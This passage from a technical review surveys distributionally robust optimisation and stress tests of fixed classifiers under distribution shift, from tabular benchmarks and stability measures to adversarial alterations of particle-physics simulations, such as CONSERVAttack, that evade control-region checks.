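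None of the robust methods in the study gave consistent gains, and the DRO results depended heavily on their settings. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2026), an expanded benchmark by the same four researchers, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was again the most common kind. The robust methods were no better overall than ordinary ones, and model type and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its budget. This is the most direct evidence that the usual forms of DRO do not protect against natural shifts in tabular data.

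### Foundation models for tables

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (October 2026) found that tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many datasets, do badly on rare groups. One such model, TabPFN, takes a table of labelled rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's label by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of the training rows, TabPFN averaged about 66% accuracy over four equally common test groups, but only about 31% on the worst.

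DR-TFM adjusts only a small network of 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of TabPFN, that influences how much each labelled row counts in the vote. One version sorts the training rows of each class into clusters and applies group DRO to the clusters, so it needs no group labels. Another builds several predictors from different parts of the training data, and its adversary can mix their predicted labels and move the inputs slightly. In one simulation, when the model made predictions for rows from small groups, labelled rows from the same group initially had a median of 23% of the vote, and group DRO raised this to 56%.

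The table shows worst-group accuracy. Kim and colleagues formed the groups by combining a two-valued attribute with the label, and averaged the lowest group accuracy over attributes and datasets. GEORGE is an older method that also applies group DRO to clusters.

| Method | Five standard datasets | Income, same state | Income, another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 46.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
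| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE | 62.9% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM, clusters | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| DR-TFM, several predictors | 69.3% | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The gain came from the group DRO objective. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters on the average loss, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% for group DRO. The clustering version also raised worst-group accuracy on these datasets by 15 to 22 points for four other foundation models.

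Most of this evidence is about rare groups, not new places. The five standard datasets involve no change of time or place, and the large gains come from counting every group equally. Because the clusters lie within classes, group DRO also gives more weight to the rarer class, which may account for part of the improvement. The income columns are a better test of natural shift. With clusters, the gain over TabPFN was 4.3 points within a state and 4.2 points between states, so the method did not specifically reduce the harm from moving to another state. With several predictors, the gain was 4.4 points within a state and 7.7 points between states.

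The moves between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan were also mild, since TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than when it stayed in the same state. On the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, both versions of DR-TFM had lower worst-group accuracy than unmodified TabPFN. Kim and colleagues did not test a move as large as the one from California to Puerto Rico.

### Why protection transfers so weakly

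The uncertainty set may leave out the real shift. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, by Namkoong, who helped develop several DRO methods and the tabular benchmark, covers about 10,000 DRO models trained on census data. Their worst-case distributions did not resemble any real state. When Namkoong and colleagues trained tree models on the worst case of a KL adversary, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved on the public insurance task, but overall accuracy fell a lot. Restricting the adversary to the variables that had actually changed did not solve the problem, because the results varied widely with the choice of variables.

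Sometimes no reweighting of the available data can help, because the data don't include the cause of the shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) studies hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome and that differ between places. Suppose that the points $(x, y)$ cluster around $(0, 0)$ in one place and around $(4, -4)$ in another, and that within each place $y$ rises by 1 when $x$ rises by 1. A straight line fitted to all the data slopes downwards, because it has to pass close to both clusters. If the two clusters have the same shape and size, group DRO gives the same line, because that line's loss is already equal in both places.

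Reddy and colleagues found that group DRO and two other robust methods learned the wrong direction in an experiment of this kind. Adding a variable related to the hidden cause improved the predictions, much as the language column did for Puerto Rico. This also helps explain why ERM trained on every available column often matches or beats methods that keep only the relationships common to all places.

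A DRO budget that is too large can also do harm. Li and colleagues simulated ten shops that pay 5, 10 or 20 per unit for stock ordered before they know the demand, and 30 per unit for emergency orders. Demand then rises by a fixed amount. DRO generally cost less than ERM when its budget was smaller than the true rise. When the budget was too large and stock cost 5 per unit, DRO ordered far more than the shops needed and cost substantially more than ERM. At 20 per unit it reacted more cautiously. The right budget therefore depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as the size of the shift.

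Poor optimisation seems less important for natural shifts. Better solutions to the inner problem made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to attacks, but ERM still did better on new photographs. In the tabular study, the choice between trees, linear models and neural networks affected accuracy more than the choice of uncertainty set. Optimising a reweighting adversary well can even make the model worse, because the adversary puts too much weight on bad data. *DORO*, a paper on DRO with outliers, reports that DRO was inaccurate and unstable on large, real tasks where the mix of subgroups changed, and attributes this directly to DRO's sensitivity to outliers.

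Model selection is a larger problem. Robust methods have more settings to tune, and tuning them on the original validation data may lead to the wrong choices. Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set from the new place helps a great deal, and Namkoong found that the method of choosing settings has a large effect. Yet a designer who has labelled data from the new place already knows something about the shift. ERM also benefits from such data, as it did in the experiments on tweets.

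### What the defenders of DRO reply

Duan and colleagues argue that these alternatives often come too late. A company that must wait a year to learn which customers have left cannot tune its model on new customers, and privacy rules can keep one hospital from using another's records. Using ERM also means choosing an uncertainty set, a very small one. They recommend that developers list the likely shifts early, simulate them, choose a method that suits them, and report the worst result along with the average.

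This is a good argument for planning, but planning depends on someone foreseeing the shift. In their example, the link between large discounts and customer loss reversed after the company made a new kind of offer. A set built from the old customers' records would protect against that change only if some of those customers had already responded in the new way.

Namkoong's reply is narrower and fits the evidence better. DRO works when a designer can describe the real shift in a few terms, such as a change in the proportions of demographic groups. Uncertainty sets should therefore be based on how distributions have differed in the past rather than on mathematical convenience. Results for group DRO and tabular foundation models support this view, since in both cases the adversary could change little more than the weights of a few groups.

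*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* extends group DRO to a richer set of shifts by training a separate final layer, or expert, for each of $m$ training environments. The adversary can pair any expert with any environment, which gives $m^2$ combinations instead of $m$ groups. With three hospitals, for example, training would also test the expert for one hospital on patients from the other two. The method often did better than existing ones on standard benchmarks. Its pairings show how models fail when they move between known environments, but a new environment can still differ in ways that none of the known ones do.

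## Stress tests of a fixed model

Robust training has given little protection against natural shifts, but developers can also use the adversary to measure how fragile a trained classifier is. They freeze the classifier and have the adversary search for the shifts it handles worst. This works for a classifier of any size, because many of these searches need only its loss on held-out examples.

### The smallest harmful shift

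An adversary with a budget finds the worst loss within that budget, but few people can say whether a KL divergence of 0.3 is a large shift. They can more easily say how much loss they would accept. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore turn the question round. They fix a loss limit $y$ and look for the smallest shift that raises the average loss to $y$. The size of that shift is the model's stability:

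$$I_y(P) = \min_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y\big\} = \max_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\},$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data and $R$ is the loss on an example. The right-hand side is a search over the single number $\lambda$. The smallest harmful shift gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, so it has the same exponential form as the worst shift within a KL budget.

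The table uses the earlier four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, which average 0.675.

| Loss limit | Smallest harmful shift (KL) | Weight on the hardest example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 43% |
| 1.41 | 0.37 | 66% |
| 2.0 | 1.39 | 100% |

No reweighting can raise the average above 2.0, so the stability for any higher limit is infinite.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to the findings of statistical studies. They look for the smallest shift that would bring an estimated effect to zero, and report $s = e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for that shift. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For the mean $\mu$ of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, the s-value is $e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. With a standard deviation of 2, a mean of 1 gives 0.88 and a mean of 4 gives 0.14.

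Their example uses four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. A straight line fitted to each has the same slope, 0.5, and the same p-value, 0.002. The s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. A moderate shift could reduce the slope to zero in two of the datasets, but no reweighting would do so in the other two. P-values don't reflect this difference because they measure only the uncertainty from a limited sample.

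A high loss limit makes stability harder to estimate, because stability then depends on the rarest and largest losses. Namkoong and colleagues proved this for losses whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution. If such losses average about 1 and the limit is 4, the error of even the best estimator shrinks no faster than roughly $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 3. When the limit is close to the average, the factor is 10.

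### Three models with similar test errors

Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on an American health survey. The models, trained only on data from 2015, used 396 features to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The adversary could change only the distribution of a few core variables, such as health status, employment and the number of home visits by healthcare professionals. They set the loss limit at an error of 44%, about three times the ordinary test error.

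| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

LightGBM had the lowest test error but was the least stable of the three models. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two models held steady. It relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a lot.

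The measure was less informative about the other two models. The random forest's measured stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, but the random forest held up as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the test may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

### Subpopulations above a minimum size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, search for the group of people or pictures on which a model does worst. The user chooses the attributes $Z$ that define groups, such as age and race, and the smallest share $\alpha$ of the data that a group may have. The search then finds

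$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big], \qquad \mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z],$$

where $Q$ ranges over the subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$. This is the worst-fraction rule, applied to the expected loss for each value of $Z$ instead of to individual losses. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of people at random, whatever their age or race. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule for individual losses collects all the mistakes into one group and gives a worst-case error of 100%. The rule for $\mu(Z)$ gives 10%, which is correct, because no group defined by age and race does worse than another.

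Nobody observes $\mu(Z)$ directly, so a second model learns to predict the loss from the attributes. Li, Namkoong and Xia use this model to pick out the worst group in data it was not trained on, then correct its prediction by the average gap between measured and predicted loss in that group. If the predicted loss averages 0.30 in the group and the measured loss averages 0.34, the estimate becomes 0.34. They can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest group size for which the worst-case loss stays below it.

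They used the search to choose among four networks that classify land use in satellite images. They ran it on images from 2003 to 2013, then checked the resulting ranking on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the networks had learned general visual features from ImageNet, and the fourth was a version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions.

| Network | Loss, old images | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images | Accuracy, new images from Africa |
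|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The IRM network had the lowest average loss on the old images but the lowest accuracy on the new ones. CLIP had by far the lowest worst-subpopulation loss, and the gap grew as the groups became smaller. It also did best on the new images. The comparison covers only four networks, one of them pretrained on far more data, so it is a single successful prediction rather than a general test of the method.

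A second example tested four models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. A linear model matched the three others even on the worst 5% of patients, so there was no reason to prefer a more complicated one. All four had losses on those patients up to six times their average, so choosing among the models did not solve the problem.

### Changing one variable and fixing others

The worst subpopulation may differ from the full population in many ways at once, including some that would not change. A new hospital may order more blood tests, for example, while treating the same kinds of patients. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, split the variables into those that stay fixed, $Z$, those that may shift, $W$, and the rest, $V$. The data distribution factors as

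$$P(V \mid W, Z)\;P(W \mid Z)\;P(Z),$$

and the adversary may change only the middle factor. It selects a subsample of a given size with the highest expected loss, but the subsample must have the same distribution of $Z$ as the full data.

They applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients at a hospital they call Hospital A. The adversary could change which patients had a laboratory test, while demographics and disease status stayed fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients there and 23% at Hospital B, which had similar patients. In the search, the ordering rate reached 23% when the subsample contained 39% of the data. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was roughly equal to its real accuracy at Hospital B, which fell well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

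This is unusually direct evidence that a worst-case search can match a natural shift. But the subsample size was chosen using Hospital B's ordering rate, and both hospitals belong to the same network. Accuracy is also a crude measure for this task. Only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the search kept that share fixed, so a rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients in every subsample.

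As the worst subsamples became smaller, the link between having sepsis and having the test weakened. The model therefore does worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively.

Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that the proof behind the confidence intervals is wrong because it mishandles errors in estimating the cutoff that defines the worst subsample. Their objection concerns the precision of the estimate and doesn't affect the definition of the shift.

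### Shifts described by a few numbers

A search can hold the right variables fixed and still produce an absurd shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simulated example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A search for the 20% of each group that the model handles worst can select only healthy patients who were tested and only sick patients who weren't, a pattern no hospital would follow.

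Their alternative describes a shift by a few numbers with a clear meaning. For a yes-or-no variable, they add a number $\delta$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Adding 0.5 for healthy patients and subtracting 0.5 for sick ones changes their testing rates to 38% and 62%, respectively. The user limits the length of the vector of these numbers, and can allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

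For small shifts, a quadratic formula approximates the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The vector $g$ and matrix $H$ come from covariances in the original data. In the simplest case, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and the shifting variable, given the variables that influence the shifting variable. A standard algorithm quickly finds the worst $\delta$ for this formula, even though the loss may curve upwards in some directions.

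Thams and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts gender from pictures of faces, a task they do not endorse. A generative model produced the faces from attributes such as baldness and lipstick, so they could create the shifted data and check each prediction. The shift had 31 parameters and a maximum length of 2. The table shows average results over 100 simulations for their method and for a direct search that reweights the existing examples.

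| Search method | Predicted accuracy after the shift | Real accuracy after the shift | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 s |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 s |

Accuracy without a shift was 91.2%. Each of 400 random shifts of the same length did less damage than a typical shift from the quadratic search. In that typical shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This suggests the network used baldness and lipstick as evidence of gender. With a maximum length of 8 instead of 2, the average drop in accuracy was 23%.

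### Lower bounds and certificates

The loss under any shift that a search finds within the budget is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the search finds no bad shift, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. Xu and colleagues' learned map, which can generate bad scenarios for a fixed system, also gives only a lower bound. A certificate proves that no shift within the budget raises the loss above a stated level, so that level is an upper bound.

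For the smallest harmful shift, the bounds are reversed. Any harmful shift gives an upper bound on the smallest one's size, and any value of $\lambda$ in the stability formula gives a lower bound. With the same four losses and a loss limit of 1.0, weights of 20%, 20%, 15% and 45% raise the average loss to 1.015 at a divergence of 0.099. Setting $\lambda = 0.3$ in the formula gives 0.068, so no shift with a divergence below this can reach the limit. The exact minimum is 0.078.

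A lower bound also has to be estimated on data that the search did not use. In the experiment with faces, the reweighting search overestimated the damage, probably because it had picked a shift whose estimated loss was high partly by chance.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler face a related problem with regression coefficients, because the exact search is hard when the other coefficients can also change. They instead fix the other coefficients at their original estimates, which can only lower the s-value, apart from sampling error. A high value therefore shows that a coefficient is unstable, but a coefficient with a low value may be unstable too.

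### How randomised inputs give a certificate

Bounds that rely on the steepest slope of the loss, like the earlier ones for Wasserstein shifts, are far too loose for deep networks. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) avoids them by adding randomness to the classifier. Before each prediction, the classifier replaces the picture $x$ with a random variation drawn from a distribution $S(x)$.

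1. Two similar pictures have similar distributions of variations. The total variation distance between $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ is at most $\psi(d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the pictures and $\psi$ is a concave function.
2. The chance of a correct answer therefore differs by at most $\psi(d)$ between the two pictures, whatever the network does.
3. If a shift moves pictures by $\varepsilon$ on average, accuracy changes by at most the average of $\psi(d)$. Because $\psi$ is concave, that average is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

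For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. If the randomised classifier is right 80% of the time on the original data, its guaranteed accuracy is about 76% for $\varepsilon = 0.1\sigma$, 60% for $0.5\sigma$ and 12% for $2\sigma$. More noise makes the guarantee decline more slowly, but it usually lowers the accuracy at the start.

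The noise can also apply to the settings of a transformation instead of the pixels. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by powers of 2 and measure distance by the size of the exponents, so a change to every pixel can still count as small. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's accuracy under random shifts of the same size.

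This guarantee applies only to the randomised classifier, not to the original one, and only to the chosen transformation. If no colour change turns one picture into another, the distance between them is infinite. The certificate therefore does not cover new photographs of the same objects, even if a person would notice little difference.

Developers can also train for a similar guarantee. In their 2026 study of target environments, Li and colleagues compared DRO with robust satisficing, a method from 2023 that starts from an acceptable loss, as the stability measure does. The designer fixes a reference loss $t$, and training looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

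$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le t + k\,W(Q,P) \quad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

For example, with $t = 0.4$ and $k = 2$, a shift of 0.3 cannot raise the loss above 1.0. DRO was the better choice when the designer knew the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing could do better when the designer knew the direction but greatly underestimated the size.

### Choosing what data to collect

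A search can direct new data collection to the variables that matter most. Gupta and Rothenhäusler studied an American job programme from the 1970s that assigned 722 people at random to training or a control group. Training raised later earnings by an estimated 820 dollars. Changing the distribution of any one of age, education or previous earnings could make this effect negative.

They then split the participants into two groups with different characteristics, in which the estimated effects were 1,637 and −848 dollars. They used data mostly from the second group, with a small share of the first mixed in, to predict the effect in the rest of the first group. They used only the averages of the three sensitive variables from that target group. Reweighting the data by the smallest KL shift that matched those averages gave a lower error than making no adjustment. Both estimates had standard errors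 of more than 650 dollars, so this is only a rough check.

None of these searches estimates how likely the harmful shift is. The stability scores from 2015 were a reason to watch the number of home visits, but they could not be used to predict whether that number would change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning, and add that the threshold should generally depend on how much settings are expected to differ. One way to judge this is to measure past differences between years or hospitals on the same scale.

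Cheng and colleagues note that historical data reflect past conditions, so the distribution a decision will face is uncertain. Li, Namkoong and Xia choose the minimum group size based on groups the user already cares about. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total.

Reweighting searches can also test only situations that the data contain. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department cannot be used to test how a model would do in intensive care, where different events occur. Such searches miss concept shifts whose cause has no column in the data, such as the language difference between California and Puerto Rico. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence when the search leaves out an important real change.

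## Particle-physics simulation: errors that standard checks miss

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions, because nobody can label a real collision with certainty, and then apply them to real data. The simulated distribution differs from the real one because of errors in the simulation, called mismodelling. The field is an unusually clean test for adversarial methods because physicists know the main sources of error, have measured the size of many of them, and check their simulations in a standard way. If an adversarial change to the simulated data passes those checks, a real simulation error of the same kind could pass them too.

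### Simulated collisions and control regions

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons, and its detectors record the particles produced. Many of these arrive in jets, narrow sprays that come from a single quark or gluon or from the decay of a heavier particle. A typical classifier separates signal, the process physicists are looking for, from background, the much more common collisions that resemble it.

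*Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (Dorigo and de Castro Manzano, 2020) lists the reasons simulations are imperfect. The theory behind them is approximate, the detector's response and some physical constants are uncertain, and the number of simulated collisions is finite. Physicists represent each known source of error by a nuisance parameter, a number whose true value they don't know exactly.

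A toy model from their review shows what such an error can cost. A classifier gives each collision a score $x$ between 0 and 1, and the scores of background collisions have the density

$$\frac{\alpha e^{-\alpha x}}{1-e^{-\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the nuisance parameter. Suppose physicists keep collisions that score above 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, 10.0% of the background passes, and if it is 1, 12.9% does. With 10,000 background collisions, physicists who wrongly assume 1.5 expect 1,005 to pass and find 1,288. They could mistake the 283 extra collisions for a new particle.

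Physicists try to catch such errors by comparing simulation with real data in control regions, parts of the data where they expect almost no signal. They usually don't look at the signal region until they have fixed the analysis. The comparison covers the histogram of each variable, the correlations between pairs of variables and often the classifier's score. In *Search for dark matter produced in association with a low-multiplicity jet* (2026), for example, the share of collisions with a high score differed between data and simulation by less than 5% in every validation sample. The physicists took this as evidence that the simulation models the inputs and their correlations well enough.

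These checks can miss errors that involve three or more variables at once. Suppose each collision has three features, each either +1 or −1. Their product is always +1 in simulated signal and always −1 in real signal, and in each case the four possible combinations are equally common. Each feature is then +1 half the time in both, and no two features are correlated, so the histograms and pairwise correlations match perfectly. But a network that had learned the product rule from simulation would misclassify every real signal collision.

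*A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of harm from an inaccurate simulation. If the simulation used for training is wrong, the network separates signal from background less well than it could, but the physics result can still be correct. If physicists also use a wrong simulation to predict how the network will behave, the result is biased. For example, if a network keeps 40 of 100 signal collisions, physicists who know this can correct for it, but those who believe it keeps 50% will conclude that there were only 80.

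Nachman calls estimating errors in many variables the biggest challenge for networks with many inputs. Physicists often compare two simulation programs and treat the difference as the uncertainty, which reduces many physical effects to one number. A network unaffected by that difference may still be sensitive to other errors in the same physics.

### A demon that alters jets

To probe errors of this kind, Nachman and Shimmin imagined a demon that alters collisions before anyone measures them. Their task was to distinguish jets produced by the decay of a Z boson, a heavy particle, from ordinary quark and gluon jets. A low-level network received up to 64 particles per jet, or about 200 numbers. A high-level network computed four quantities for the whole jet, including mass and momentum, and used only those. The low-level network had an AUROC of 0.88 and the high-level one 0.79.

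Physicists judge such a classifier by discovery significance, which is roughly the number of signal collisions divided by the square root of the number of background collisions. A classifier that keeps a share $\epsilon_S$ of the signal and $\epsilon_B$ of the background multiplies the significance by

$$\frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}.$$

Keeping half the signal and 4% of the background gives a factor of 2.5, about the best the low-level network achieved. The high-level network reached about 1.5.

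The simpler of the two attacks changed each signal jet in ten small steps along the sign of the gradient to make it look like background. No particle's momentum changed by more than about 1%, but both networks lost about 30% of their significance. For the high-level network, the best score threshold also moved. At the old threshold, that network would have multiplied significance by a factor below 1, which is worse than using no classifier.

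That attack left the background alone and had no rule to keep measurable quantities fixed, so Nachman and Shimmin also trained a network $g$ to alter signal and background jets alike, by up to about 2% per particle. For a signal jet $J$, with $f$ as the classifier's signal score, $g$ minimises the cross-entropy $-\log(1-f(g(J)))$, which pushes the score towards background. For a background jet it minimises

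$$\lambda_c\big(f(J)-f(g(J))\big)^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(O_k(J)-O_k(g(J))\big)^2,$$

where the $O_k$ are the jet's mass and momentum. Background jets therefore keep roughly the same mass, momentum and score, and these are the quantities that physicists can check in a control region.

The low-level network's significance was about 25% lower than the unaltered simulation predicted, and the high-level network's was about 15% lower. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a 25% loss is equivalent to discarding 44% of the collisions. The control region did not reveal the error, because the chi-squared statistics for score, momentum and mass showed good agreement (14.7, 25.0 and 37.8, with 14, 40 and 40 degrees of freedom). In a real search, physicists could have missed a new particle or wrongly ruled out a theory.

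The high-level network was harder to attack partly because it gets much of its power from the jet's mass, which the rules required the adversary to preserve. The low-level network was still the better choice after the attack, with a factor of about 1.9 compared with 1.3. When Nachman and Shimmin stopped training the low-level network early, once it matched the high-level network's performance, the attack had almost no effect on it. They suggest early stopping as a possible safeguard, but networks trained from some random starting points did not follow this trend.

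### CONSERVAttack

Nachman and Shimmin kept the mass of each background jet nearly fixed, although physicists can only compare whole distributions. They suggested that a later adversary could change individual jets more freely, as long as the distributions stayed the same. Flek, Jung and colleagues built an adversary of this kind in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025). It replaces some of a collision's features with random draws from those features' histograms, trying up to 100 times to change the prediction. The histograms barely change, but the correlations between the shuffled features shrink towards zero, so a physicist who compared correlations would notice the change.

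Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, therefore made their adversary preserve both. Their algorithm, CONSERVAttack, works as follows.

1. For each collision, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to every feature and keep only its sign.
2. For each feature, list possible changes of different sizes in the direction that raises the loss.
3. For each possible change, compute how much it would disturb the histogram of that feature and the correlations between features over the whole dataset.
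4. Make the change with the lowest total disturbance, or no change if every option exceeds a set limit.
5. Leave a collision alone once its predicted class has changed, but keep counting it in the histograms and correlations. Repeat ten times.

The disturbance in steps 3 and 4 is

$$\alpha\,D_{\text{JS}} + \beta\,\frac{\|C_{\text{adv}}-C_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|C_{\text{clean}}\|}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance $D_{\text{JS}}$ between two histograms $p$ and $q$ is the square root of the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|m)$, where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. Moving 2% of the data between two equally full bins gives a distance of about 0.014. The second term is the relative change in the correlation matrix $C$, where $\|C\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Trying many changes takes little compute because altering one value affects only two bins of a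 histogram and one row and column of the matrix.

Bechtle and colleagues measured success by the fooling ratio, the fraction of inputs whose predicted class changes. The Higgs task was to separate collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background, using 30 features. Over ten runs, the fooling ratio averaged 0.89. The histogram distance stayed below 0.02 in all runs but one, and the relative change in the correlations stayed below 0.2. A second task used 87 features to classify jets by whether the collision had produced two top quarks or two W bosons. The fooling ratio was 0.675, with a histogram distance of 0.045 and a correlation change of 0.18.

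Such changes are easier to notice with more data. Bechtle and colleagues set no threshold for statistical significance and judged the agreement by eye. Two independent samples of 50,000 collisions, sorted into 200 bins, would differ by a distance of about 0.03 by chance alone, so a distance of 0.02 would go unnoticed. With a million collisions in each sample, the chance difference falls to about 0.007, and a distance of 0.02 would be noticeable. For 30 otherwise uncorrelated features, a correlation change of 0.2 is equivalent to shifting every pairwise correlation by about 0.04, which would also be noticeable in a large sample.

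CONSERVAttack also doesn't constrain the classifier's score. Nachman and Shimmin's adversary had to leave the scores of background jets unchanged, because physicists compare real and simulated scores in control regions. If 89% of predictions changed in a control region that is mostly background, the scores would probably look very different from the simulated ones. The high fooling ratio therefore shows that matching the inputs isn't enough, but not that an error this large could pass the full set of checks.

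In a variant of the attack that is closer to real practice, Bechtle and colleagues split the Higgs data by an estimate of the decaying particle's mass, treated the low-mass part as the control region and limited the disturbance only there. The fooling ratio was nearly 0.8 overall and close to 1 in the signal region, where the adversary could make any change. The signal-region ratio is weak evidence about the classifier, since an adversary without limits can fool any classifier.

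Another variant preserved distance correlation, which also detects non-linear relations between two features. Distance correlation takes so much computation that Bechtle and colleagues used only 2,500 altered collisions for training and 1,000 for testing. This variant's fooling ratio was clearly lower than the original attack's on equally small samples, so part of the original attack's success came from changing relations that ordinary correlations don't detect.

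### Retraining, a detector and real collisions

Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences on the Higgs task. They used attacks prepared against separately trained networks of the same design, because a simulation error would not depend on one network's weights. These attacks fooled the undefended networks about 70% of the time. Ten rounds of retraining on altered collisions reduced this rate to about 20% on average, or 15% for the best round of each run.

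The other defence is a second network trained to tell altered collisions from ordinary ones. After this detector removed the collisions it flagged as altered, the fooling ratio fell to between 0.05 and 0.08. A network that uses all the features together can therefore detect most of the alterations.

Bechtle and colleagues also ran a detector from the jet task on real collisions that the CMS experiment at the LHC recorded in 2012. At strict settings it accepted about 80% of both the real and the simulated collisions, although its training had included no real ones. Its results on real data varied more from run to run. Real collisions therefore don't look like the ones that CONSERVAttack produces, which is evidence against this particular kind of error. But the detector was trained to recognize only one kind of alteration, so the test doesn't rule out others.

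More ordinary simulated collisions triggered the detector in two, three or four of ten runs than chance would predict if all collisions were equally hard. Bechtle and colleagues read this as a sign that some simulated collisions resemble adversarial ones. A simpler explanation is that some collisions are harder to classify than others.

### Staying within measured uncertainties

CONSERVAttack limits what happens to the dataset as a whole, but a single collision can change by more than any measurement error would allow. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, had already set limits for each collision. Their attack minimises

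$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i^0-x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x)-g\big)^2,$$

where $x_i^0$ is the measured value of feature $i$, $x_i$ its altered value, $\sigma_i$ its uncertainty, $f$ the score of the predicted class and $g$ the target score, usually 0. With $\beta=1$ and a score that starts near 1, doing nothing costs about 1. Changing the prediction is therefore worthwhile only if the average squared change is less than about one squared uncertainty. Multiplying every $\sigma_i$ by a factor $s$ and raising it step by step shows how large the uncertainties must be before the prediction changes.

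They applied this to seven candidate tau neutrinos found by IceCube, a detector buried in the ice at the South Pole. With a realistic uncertainty of 10% on each recorded signal, one candidate changed class. The other six changed only at uncertainties of about 100%, which measurements exclude. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually changed class at $s$ of 1 or less, while real tau neutrinos needed a much larger $s$. The candidate that changed class at 10% is therefore doubtful, which is in line with the original analysis's estimated background of about 0.5 events.

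The test is less informative when the uncertainties are unknown. For a CMS jet classifier with more than 600 inputs, Flek, Janik and colleagues gave every input the same nominal uncertainty and note that the resulting values of $s$ have no physical meaning.

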